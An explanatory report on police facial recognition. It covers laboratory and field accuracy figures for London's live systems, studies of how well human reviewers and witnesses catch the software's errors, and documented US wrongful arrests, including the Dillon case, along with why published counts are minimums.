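The test was easier than a search for fugitives in several ways. The laboratory took the volunteers' watchlist photographs within a day or two of the walks, while a custody photograph may be years old. The laboratory also asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. All five days were bright and sunny. In Cardiff the heat disabled the cameras, and their replacement recognised fewer people until the laboratory changed the settings and ran the recording again. In a live police search, anyone missed the first time could have walked away before the rerun. However, compression of the saved video may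 have lowered the results somewhat.

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026) published a test of another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, on the same 2022 data. Reusing the recordings lets police compare products on identical footage, but it also means each product is tested under the same good weather and with the same fresh photographs.

### Crowds, height and skin colour

Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, or between men and women, in how often the software found volunteers at a threshold of 0.60. The software found 83% of black women and 90% of everyone else. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the laboratory's 5% cut-off. The system therefore only just met the laboratory's standard for being equitable, and that standard is weak when the group has 60 black women.

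The software also found only 84% of people under 21, compared with 93% of those over 42. This was partly because the cadets all came on the most crowded day, when taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. That day, the software found 91% of people taller than 170 cm and 77% of shorter people, a gap that a test on portraits could not have revealed.

For false alerts, the differences depended on the threshold. The table counts the volunteers who set off at least one false alert against the 178,000 photographs:

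| Threshold | Asian (98 people) | Black (111 people) | White (170 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.56, one in five black volunteers set off a false alert, compared with one in 57 white volunteers. Mansfield told a parliamentary committee that the system showed a bias against black people at low thresholds, but that he believed the police did not use them, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Big Brother Watch (2023) took the test to confirm significant race and sex bias that police could only reduce through their settings. The results are compatible with both views. At 0.64 the laboratory found no false alerts for anyone, but that protection lasts only while the police keep the threshold there, and police chiefs did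 lower it again for searches of the Police National Database.

### Seventeen false alerts in 2026

The Met now uses 0.64. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists nearly 300 deployments up to 16 October. In total, they involved about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests, and 17 of the alerts were false.

That is one false alert for about 270,000 faces, and 0.6% of alerts. On the police's figures, London's system is therefore no longer wrong in most of its alerts. At the rate of one false alert in 6,000 faces, the same crowds would have produced about 775 false alerts, and more with the current watchlists of around 18,000 photographs. The higher threshold probably accounts for much of the difference. The choice of streets probably also accounts for much of the change in the share of correct alerts, because the Met sends most of its vans to what it calls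 crime hotspots. About one face in 1,600 sets off an alert that the Met records as true.

The Met's table still divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned. At Croydon on 9 January, one of nine alerts was false, and the table gives the "False Alert Rate" as 0.01%. Dividing by alerts would give 11%, which is not very informative either when there are only nine alerts. Over a whole year, though, the share of alerts that are false is meaningful, and the police have no reason to avoid reporting it.

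The police's counts call for some caution, though the problems don't come close to reversing the overall result. The table has separate columns for true and false alerts that officers could not confirm, with about 50 alerts in the first and none in the second. If all 50 were false, the share of false alerts would rise to 2.3%, which is still low. The table also contains clerical errors. For example, the false alert rate printed for Uxbridge on 1 October is a hundred times too small.

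Critics have had to change their argument as the figures improved. SE Londoner, a local news site, calculated from deployment records that the false share of alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure matches the seven out of eight at Oxford Circus, so it may rest on very few alerts, but the fall is real. Per-face rates did make the early system look much better than it was to an officer receiving its alerts, but that objection has little force against the London figures of 2026.

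Big Brother Watch (2025) now objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports that the Met made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025, so 54% of alerts led to no arrest. The objection concerns who is on the watchlist and what the police do with an alert. It doesn't show that the software misidentified anyone, because police may have no grounds to arrest a person who was correctly identified.

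The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that ten of the alerts that year were false and that eight of the ten people were black. The Met says the imbalance is not statistically significant. That depends on who walked past and who was on the watchlist. If 40% of the passers-by had been black and everyone had been equally likely to set off a false alert, there would have been about a 1% chance that at least eight of the ten would be black. That chance reaches 5% only if about half of the passers-by were black. The deployment table does not record their ethnicity, so outsiders can't use it to determine whether the Met is right. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias precisely, but that is not evidence that no bias exists.

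A trial by London's rail police shows that a low error rate does not make a system useful. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the force spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. It had fewer false matches per face scanned than the Met.

### Shaun Thompson's brother

The Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist, and police stopped Thompson in central London, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police’s live facial recognition policy*. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. SE Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents.

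Siblings look alike and may live near each other and use the same streets, so a watchlist can put a wanted person's brother at much greater risk of a false alert than the average passer-by. A rate of one in 270,000 does not measure his risk.

The Met says nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert. This is consistent with Thompson's case, because the police detained and questioned him without arresting him. Counting only arrests leaves out that kind of harm.

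Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the Met had adopted in September 2024. On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled against them in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The judges considered whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's human rights. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Fussey and Murray had thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the earlier trials unlawful, partly because the Met had published no clear guidance on them. The ruling concerns a later policy, so it does not contradict their view.

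The case did not test the software either. But in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, made a claim about its accuracy, saying that more than three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year, "resulting in just 12 false alerts". He did not say how many wanted people the cameras had failed to recognise.

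### The people who set off no alert

The police could not have calculated that figure from their alerts. The software gives no alert when it misses a wanted person, so the alerts don't show how many it missed. Eight true alerts could mean that ten wanted people passed and the system found 80% of them, or that 80 passed and it found 10%.

The Met's 2026 table includes about 2,860 alerts that were not recorded as false. If the system finds 79% of wanted people, as it did with volunteers at a threshold of 0.64, then about 3,620 wanted people walked past and it missed 760. If old photographs and lowered heads reduce that rate to 50%, then about 5,720 walked past and it missed 2,860. The alerts, arrests and false alert rate would be the same in both cases.

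Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after 180,000 faces produced 61 alerts, all correct. By the ISO/IEC rule of thumb, 61 correct alerts show only that the share of false ones is probably below about 5%. The alerts don't measure misses, so a system that recognised only one wanted person in a hundred could have the same record.

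Publishing only false alerts also encourages a high threshold, because raising it improves the published figures while the additional misses go unreported. In Mansfield's test, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 with the same face detection settings removed all the false alerts but increased the share of volunteers the system missed from 15% to 21%. That may well be a good trade for the public, but people need both numbers to judge it.

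To measure misses, the police have to put volunteers on the watchlist, send them past the cameras and count how many the system finds, as the laboratory did in 2022. They could repeat this at ordinary deployments, in winter as well as summer, with watchlist photographs that are several years old. Even then, they would not count wanted people who see the signs announcing the cameras and take another street.

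## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

The Home Office and Amazon both answered their critics by pointing out that a person checks the matches. Police forces also commonly say that the software only offers a lead and a person decides what to do with it. According to Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, an American police chiefs' association calls the review of candidate matches "arguably the most important" step. Merino and colleagues think that people who blame wrongful arrests on the software alone misunderstand how police should use it.

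This defence relies heavily on the reviewer. A search that returns a fixed number of candidates has an FPIR of 100%, so when the person in the probe isn't in the gallery, the reviewer has to reject everybody on the list. The software helps little with this, since NIST points out that developers do not build face recognition algorithms to rule people out. NIST expects the reviewer to decide whether two pictures show the same person, show different people, or are too poor to tell. It also warns that reviewers make mistakes.

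### Eight passport photographs

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how many errors human reviewers catch. They tested staff of the Australian Passport Office, who use face recognition to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. For each applicant, software from Cognitec searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight of other people that looked most like the applicant. In half the lists, White and colleagues replaced the lowest-ranked of these with the applicant's own previous photograph, which was six to ten years old on average. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant wasn't in the list.

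| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day in their normal work and averaged eight years in the job, but they did no better than untrained people. Length of service made no difference. Scores among the passport officers, including the examiners, ranged from 20% to 85%.

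Later papers often cite this study for an accuracy of about 70%, but that was the score of the seven examiners, not of the staff who do the routine checking. The examiners missed the right person as often as everyone else did, but they were less likely to pick the wrong person, the error that matters most to an innocent person on the list.

The time limit probably doesn't explain the low scores. In an earlier experiment without a limit on each list, 36 students got 45% right for adults and 39% for children. People also make errors when there is no list. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers who compared photographs with people standing in front of them accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

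White, Dunn and colleagues suggest halving an algorithm's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of the software and its users together. That is too crude for a general rule. A third of their lists were for children, whose faces change quickly, and the software was older than the deep neural networks that now dominate. On the other hand, the applicant was on half of their lists, while real passport fraud may occur in only one application in 400. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, so staff may do worse at work than they did in the test.

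### Longer lists and better algorithms

A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it is harder to review. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) found that both novices and experienced reviewers picked more wrong people and fewer right ones from lists of 100 photographs than from shorter lists. They were also slower and less confident with the longer lists. Accurate answers tended to come quickly, and reviewers who had searched without success tended to guess. But a police force that cut the list to a few names would lose some of the correct leads further down.

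Better software doesn't necessarily make the review easier either. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Clothier and colleagues, in which reviewers did worse with lists from newer algorithms than with lists from older ones. They were worse both at finding the right person and at rejecting everyone when the right person was absent. A strong algorithm fills the list with people who look like the person in the probe, without the obvious mismatches that a weak one includes.

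The best evidence for human review comes from *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used four commercial algorithms to find pairs of different people with high similarity scores, and showed the pairs to 801 untrained volunteers. All the photographs were good quality. Each volunteer judged twelve pairs, nine of which showed different people.

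The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that would pass only a loose threshold, with an FMR between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They accepted 21% of those that would pass a strict threshold, with an FMR between one in 100,000 and one in a million. So even in the hardest group, untrained people caught about four in five of the software's false matches. But they also failed to accept a third of the true matches, all of which had higher similarity scores than any of the false ones.

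Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict thresholds make human oversight less effective, but that doesn't make a loose threshold safer. If a stricter threshold lowers the false match rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the reviewer sees a hundredth as many false matches. Even if the reviewer then accepts 2.5 times as large a share of them, about a fortieth as many get through.

A detective who searches without a threshold gets no such benefit. In a gallery of 12 million people, the highest-scoring stranger typically has a score that only about one in 12 million pairs of strangers would reach. That is a closer likeness than any false match in the experiment, and Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse on such pairs.

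They also found that volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Their recommendation that buyers consider this is sensible, but the result is based on three pairs per algorithm in each group, so a different choice of pairs might change which algorithm looks best.

### Ten pixels between the eyes

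Pictures from security cameras are often much smaller than passport photographs. Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of mugshots, in which one picture was sharp and the other had only a few pixels between the centres of the eyes. US forensic guidance says that face recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128. The participants had 15 seconds for each pair and could answer no, probably not, unsure, probably yes or yes. Certainty in the table counts a plain yes or no as 100%, a "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. The last column shows ArcFace's results on the same pairs:

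| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

When the pictures went from 30 pixels to ten, reviewers' accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, but their certainty fell by only two. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that a picture is good enough to judge. Merino and colleagues appear to have counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so the 35.9% accuracy doesn't mean that people did worse than chance.

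At ten pixels, the software was still right about nearly every pair, so a reviewer who overruled it would usually have been wrong. At five pixels, neither was useful. Real stills may be harder for both, since Merino and colleagues made the small pictures by shrinking clean mugshots, which lack the blur, shadows and odd angles of shop camera images. They also tested pairs, which are easier to judge than a list, and none of the participants had training.

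### What the software's answer does to the reviewer

The people in these experiments did not know how confident the software was about each match. Police reviewers often do, and knowing it changes how alike the faces seem to them.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate pairs of faces on a seven-step scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Most volunteers also saw a label with each pair, supposedly from a computer or another person. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person", and the other half saw it labelled "different people". The label moved their ratings by a full step. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a person or a computer, although volunteers said they trusted computers more.

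Fysh and Bindemann (*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, 2018) had found a similar effect and suggested that labels drew people's attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues found that volunteers with labels were just as good at telling true matches from false ones as those without, but the labels changed how much likeness they required before saying "same person". Telling reviewers to concentrate harder may therefore not remove the bias.

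The effect is larger when part of a face is hidden. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the experiment with 150 people and drew a mask on one face in some of the pairs. These are the shares of different-person pairs that people wrongly accepted:

| Faces | Told "different people" | Told "same person" |
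|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 16% | 21% |
| One face masked | 13% | 33% |

The difference for uncovered faces is small enough to be chance. For masked faces, reviewers made about two and a half times as many false matches when the software wrongly identified two faces as the same person, and they were as sure of their answers as they were without masks. In a second experiment, with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues found that masks increased the software's influence less when reviewers were told it could make mistakes.

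Some systems display a candidate's criminal record. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare stills from real surveillance cameras with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the candidate with the 98 as looking most like the offender, but they were no more likely to pick him than the others. In the other task, participants were told that one candidate had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of those who picked somebody, 51% picked the man with the similar crimes and 26% picked the man who had supposedly been in prison.

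That last figure suggests that many participants weren't reading carefully, and most of them did badly on an attention check. The two tasks also used faces of different races, so the study can't show that a criminal record has more influence than a score. But these problems don't easily explain why people were so willing to choose. When the correct person wasn't on the list, 74% still picked a candidate in the first task and 57% did in the second.

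### Reviewers who do better

*Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) gave a candidate-list test to people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The most strictly selected group did far better than ordinary participants and about as well as trained facial examiners, but still got only 73.4% of the lists right.

Combining judgments helps more. In *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (White, Phillips and colleagues, 2015), experienced forensic examiners beat both untrained people and the algorithms of the time on three hard tests. Pooling several examiners' answers produced nearly perfect results. Phillips and colleagues (2018) then combined examiners with algorithms. One examiner together with the leading algorithm achieved perfect accuracy, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly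 mistakes* (2018). The test had only 20 pairs, so by the ISO/IEC rule of thumb a perfect score shows only that the error rate is probably below about 15%.

These gains depend on people and software reaching their answers separately. If they make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of them out. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first tends to repeat its errors, so much of the benefit disappears. The 2018 result is evidence that a police force could get excellent results by combining separate judgments, but not that an officer who approves or rejects the software's suggestions will do equally well.

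Stewart and Kukucka propose several ways to keep the judgments separate. The system would shuffle the candidates and hide their scores and criminal records, at least until the reviewer had recorded a decision. A second reviewer would then judge the same faces without knowing the first reviewer's decision. They also suggest adding lookalikes who can't have committed the crime, such as people who died before it happened. A force could then learn its own error rate by counting how often its reviewers picked one of these lookalikes.

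Few American agencies seem close to this. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### A lookalike in the lineup

After a reviewer accepts a candidate, police may show a witness a lineup that includes that person's photograph. An American lineup usually has six photographs, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, the police appear to have a second source that agrees with the software.

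Argueta and colleagues tested what happens when the software has found an innocent lookalike. They took police mugshots of black men and chose eight of the men to play the culprit. For each one, they used ArcFace to search galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs, none of which showed him, and picked the highest-scoring stranger from each. The average similarity between culprit and stranger, measured by the cosine of the angle between their templates, rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41 as the galleries grew.

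The witnesses were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each held a photograph of the culprit and had to pick out four other pictures of him from a pile of eight, which took between one and five minutes. After a one-minute break, they looked at six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each was the man they remembered. Every student went through this six times, with a different culprit each time. The fillers for each culprit stayed the same, while the sixth photograph showed either the culprit or one of the three lookalikes:

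| | Culprit present | Lookalike from 500 | Lookalike from 5,000 | Lookalike from 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the culprit | 54.9% | – | – | – |
| Chose the lookalike | – | 8.2% | 8.7% | 20.2% |
| Chose a filler | 14.7% | 32.2% | 34.1% | 42.3% |
| Chose nobody | 30.4% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 37.5% |
| Average confidence in a choice, out of 10 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

The largest gallery more than doubled the share of lineups in which the student chose the innocent lookalike. If the students who picked someone had picked at random, the lookalike would have received one in six of their choices. He received about one in five with the two smaller galleries and one in three with the largest. The fillers still gave him some protection, because the police can recognise the mistake when a witness picks a filler.

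The increase is unlikely to be chance, but it is based on 21 choices in 104 lineups. The results for 500 and 5,000 photographs were almost the same, so the experiment shows a jump at 24,000 rather than a steady rise. The 24,000-photograph gallery also came from a later release of the mugshot collection than the other two, and only about half of the students saw lineups based on it. The fillers always came from the 5,000-photograph gallery, so the lookalike from the largest gallery may have stood out partly because the fillers came from a smaller pool.

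Argueta and colleagues also conclude that large galleries make witnesses surer of their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Confidence was significantly higher with the largest gallery than with 5,000 photographs, but not significantly higher than with 500. The averages also include students who chose a filler, so they don't show how sure students were about the lookalike.

The students in the experiment had a long, calm look at a face while sorting photographs and had to remember it for only a minute, whereas a real witness, such as a robbery victim, may have had a few frightened seconds and then weeks of waiting. The experiment used eight culprits, all of them black men, so the results may also not hold for other faces. It left out the examiner who would normally choose from the list and might have rejected some of the lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues doubt that including an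 examiner would change the overall result, because the top candidates from a large gallery all tend to resemble the probe.

Real galleries hold millions of photographs, so Argueta and colleagues expect real witnesses to choose the lookalike even more often, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Why the witness is not a second opinion

Two pieces of evidence support each other best when an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. A face search and a lineup don't meet that condition, because the software selects a man who looks like the culprit and the police then ask a witness whether he looks like the culprit. If he is innocent, the resemblance that led the software to select him can mislead the witness too.

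The students' choices give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the police think there is an even chance that the search has found the culprit and an even chance that it has found a lookalike. Students chose the culprit in 54.9% of the lineups that included him and the lookalike from the smallest gallery in 8.2%. At those rates, a witness who picks the suspect raises the chance that he is the culprit from 50% to 87%:

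0.549 / (0.549 + 0.082) ≈ 0.87

With a lookalike from the largest gallery, the 8.2% rises to 20.2%, and the chance that an identified suspect is the culprit falls to 73%. The witness's choice is still evidence, but more than a quarter of the suspects identified this way would be innocent. That share would be higher if the search had a less than even chance of finding the culprit, as it might when many offenders aren't in the gallery.

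Phone records, stolen goods or an alibi can be a better check, because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like. The American Psychological Association's guidelines say that police should have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone of the specific crime before putting that person in a lineup. The guidelines leave open whether a face recognition match is enough by itself, but Indiana has since answered that question in law.

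## What do the wrongful arrests show?

By June 2026 the ACLU knew of fifteen people whom American police had wrongly arrested because of an incorrect face recognition result, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from plaintiffs' allegations in lawsuits, which a court may never test. These accounts are most reliable where the lawyers quote the police's own notes and warrants.

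### Ninth on a list of 243

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020. The Michigan State Police had run the face search with a poor still from a surveillance camera, and the software returned 243 candidates. Argueta and colleagues recount that the examiner chose Williams, the ninth candidate. If every candidate was a different person, at least 242 of them were innocent.

The examiner reviewed the software's list and chose Williams, an innocent man, over eight people with higher scores. Police then put his photograph in a lineup, and a witness picked it. Williams spent about thirty hours in custody.

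Three years later, in February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face recognition search returned an old booking photograph of her. The victim picked her from a lineup that used a different photograph, from an old driving licence, although a newer licence photograph existed. Changing the photograph didn't make the lineup independent of the search, but a recent one would at least have tested whether she still looked like the carjacker.

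Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the victim's description of the carjacker did not mention a pregnancy, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that surveillance footage showed a woman who was not pregnant. An officer could have noticed this mismatch without knowing anything about face recognition. Police arrested Woodruff at home while she was getting her children ready for school and held her for 10 or 11 hours, depending on the account. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

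### A "93 percent match", 300 miles away

Police arrested Robert Dillon in Florida in August 2024, and his case has a much fuller public record. His lawyers describe it in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court on 10 June. They mark some claims "upon information and belief", which means they believe these claims but can't yet prove them.

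On 2 November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him, and the restaurant's cameras recorded him. The lawyers believe that an officer used a phone to photograph the footage on a computer screen, and that police searched with those photographs instead of an image from the video file. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned to one side. The lawyers also believe that he had ordered by app and that police never asked for the ordering records, which might have included his name.

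A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search on FACES, a system the Pinellas County sheriff operates for police across Florida. In 2022 it held more than 38.5 million images, including driving licence photographs. That is about 1,600 times the size of the largest gallery in the lineup experiment. FACES uses IDEMIA algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. These may have been older than the IDEMIA algorithms near the top of NIST's tables.

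The sergeant emailed the result to the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, who recorded it in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features". The lawyers believe the sergeant did not warn him in the email that this was only a lead, or tell him how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

O'Connell called Dillon the same day. Dillon, a crab fisherman, lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

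In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. More than two months had passed since that night, when she had been busy working and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. She had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, which is hard to reconcile with Dillon living 300 miles away. The police never showed the photographs to the girl.

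The lawyers also object to the other five photographs. They argue that police choose fillers who resemble the suspect, and here the suspect, Dillon, was himself a lookalike of the man on the video. The fillers were therefore chosen to resemble Dillon rather than the man on the video, so Dillon was probably the closest of the six to the man the manager remembered.

Two days after the lineup, an analyst searched the records of the county's licence plate readers and found neither of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was the only check the police made that didn't depend on his face, and it didn't support the match. It didn't prove him innocent either, since he could have come in somebody else's car.

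The case file has no entries for the next six months. On 31 July O'Connell applied for a warrant. He cited the 93% and the manager's choice, and described the man she had picked as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A reader would have thought these were two pieces of evidence that agreed. O'Connell left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Judges are supposed to be an independent check on the police, but this one could weigh only what the application contained.

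The police department already had a rule, in place since April 2022, that FACES results were "strictly investigative leads" and that officers must make their own identification before acting. The rule did not specify what further evidence officers needed or what they had to tell a judge. An officer could read it as allowing what O'Connell did, because a lineup looks like the police's own identification.

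Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks after the arrest, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). He had sent them text messages indicating that he spent the day of the incident at work as usual. It took him nearly a year to have the arrest removed from his record.

The two Jacksonville agencies told ABC that they could not comment. The Pinellas sheriff's office, which runs the system, denied that it had failed to train users and said that face recognition results "are never 'matches'". It added that the officer was wrong to find grounds for an arrest solely because Dillon's photograph had appeared in the results, and that only an officer who did so could be liable. Its denial about training is hard to reconcile with O'Connell's notes, which attribute the word "match" to the sergeant who ran the search.

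### Suspects in other states

Five of the fifteen people lived far from the crime. Without a face search, the police would have had no reason to consider them. Searching a large gallery can lead police to an offender who has travelled, but it can just as easily lead them to a lookalike anywhere in the country.

Angela Lipps was babysitting four children in Tennessee in July 2025 when US marshals arrested her for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She spent nearly six months in jail, could not pay her bills and lost her home. In September 2026 she sued, alleging that Fargo police treated a face recognition result as enough for an arrest without other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). She is seeking $10 million from the city, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison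 software.

In the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, the police did not run the face search themselves. Somebody had impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, the bank's investigator sent a picture of the culprit to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. A person on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the identification came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in the other two counties only that someone had "recognized" Williams and that she was a suspect in the first county's case.

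A possible match from an unknown person's software was thus being treated as an identification by the time it reached the second and third counties. Detectives compared the pictures themselves, thought the two women looked alike and obtained warrants. One of the fraudulent cheques was made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, and nobody investigated it. Williams spent six months in jail. After the last charges were dropped, jail staff released her in December, halfway across the country from home, without a phone or money.

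In these and other cases the police had, or could easily have obtained, evidence that pointed to somebody else:

| Person | Police force | Arrested | First publicly reported | Evidence against the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | He was miles away; DNA and fingerprint results were still to come |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | Tattoos covered his arms |
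| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | June 2021 | April 2026 | She lived in Oklahoma |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | November 2022 | January 2023 | He had never been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
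| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | July 2025 | March 2026 | She lived in Tennessee |

The ACLU of Florida argues that the wrongful arrests all followed essentially the same pattern: police treated a search result as nearly certain, someone confirmed it by eye, and police made an arrest without meaningful independent evidence. But when an officer checks an alibi and drops the lead, no wrongful arrest follows. A list of wrongful arrests therefore includes only cases in which such checks failed, and can't show how often they work.

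The wrongful arrests show that a policy of treating matches as leads is not enough to prevent them, since Jacksonville Beach had such a policy. Better software would not have removed the problem either, because a search without a threshold returns somebody even when the offender isn't in the gallery.

### Nine, fourteen, fifteen or seventeen

Published counts differ mainly because they were made at different times. The Federation of American Scientists counted "at least nine" documented arrests as of March 2026. According to the dates in Dillon's complaint, at least eleven cases were already public by the end of that month, so the nine was probably an older figure. Yu and Wessler listed fourteen people when Kimberlee Williams's case became public in April. The fifteenth was Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office jailed for nearly three months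 over a car theft. Biometric Update called Dillon the fifteenth, but he was already among the fourteen.

At least two more people seem to belong on the list. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective in Kentucky, and *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old father in Jacksonville whom it calls "Nick". The total is now at least seventeen, unless the ACLU has already counted Nick under his real name.

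Lists also depend on what counts as a wrongful arrest. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 crack cocaine deal, maintained that FACES had returned the wrong man, but he could not obtain the material he needed to challenge it. Dillon's lawyers describe Lynch's case, but the ACLU does not appear to count it. No list of arrests covers the customers of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. Its staff confronted people as shoplifters because of bad matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the chain from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

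All of these counts are minimums. Dillon's complaint gives the dates of arrest and first public report for twelve people. Half of those cases took eleven months or longer to become public. Christopher Gatlin's took almost three and a half years and Kimberlee Williams's nearly five, so some wrongful arrests from 2024 and 2025 are probably not public yet.

Other wrongful arrests may never become public. The *State v. Tolbert brief* from NACDL, a criminal defence lawyers' association, cites a *Washington Post* investigation headlined "Police Seldom Disclose Use of Facial Recognition Despite False Arrests". Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains how police can hide a search by building the case on evidence they find later, such as a car, stolen property or a confession, and never mentioning the software that first led them to the defendant. A defendant who doesn't know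 about the search can't challenge it, and a guilty plea would end the case. Even exoneration can hide a case, because the person may then ask a court to expunge the arrest record, as Nick did.

### A count without a denominator

Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the number of chances to make one, and nobody has either for police face searches in the United States. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month. At that pace, it would have handled about 670,000 in the seven years after the first arrest on the ACLU's list. Dividing the fifteen known arrests by those searches gives about one in 45,000, and including the country's other systems would make the figure smaller.

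That figure would be meaningless as an error rate. It leaves out undiscovered wrongful arrests and false matches that did not lead to an arrest. If O'Connell had believed Dillon on the telephone, the match would still have been wrong, but no lawsuit would have revealed it. Many searches also produce no suspect, so a rate that includes them is a poor measure of the danger to a person whom police do pursue. The relevant figure for that person is the share of wrong identifications among those that police act on.

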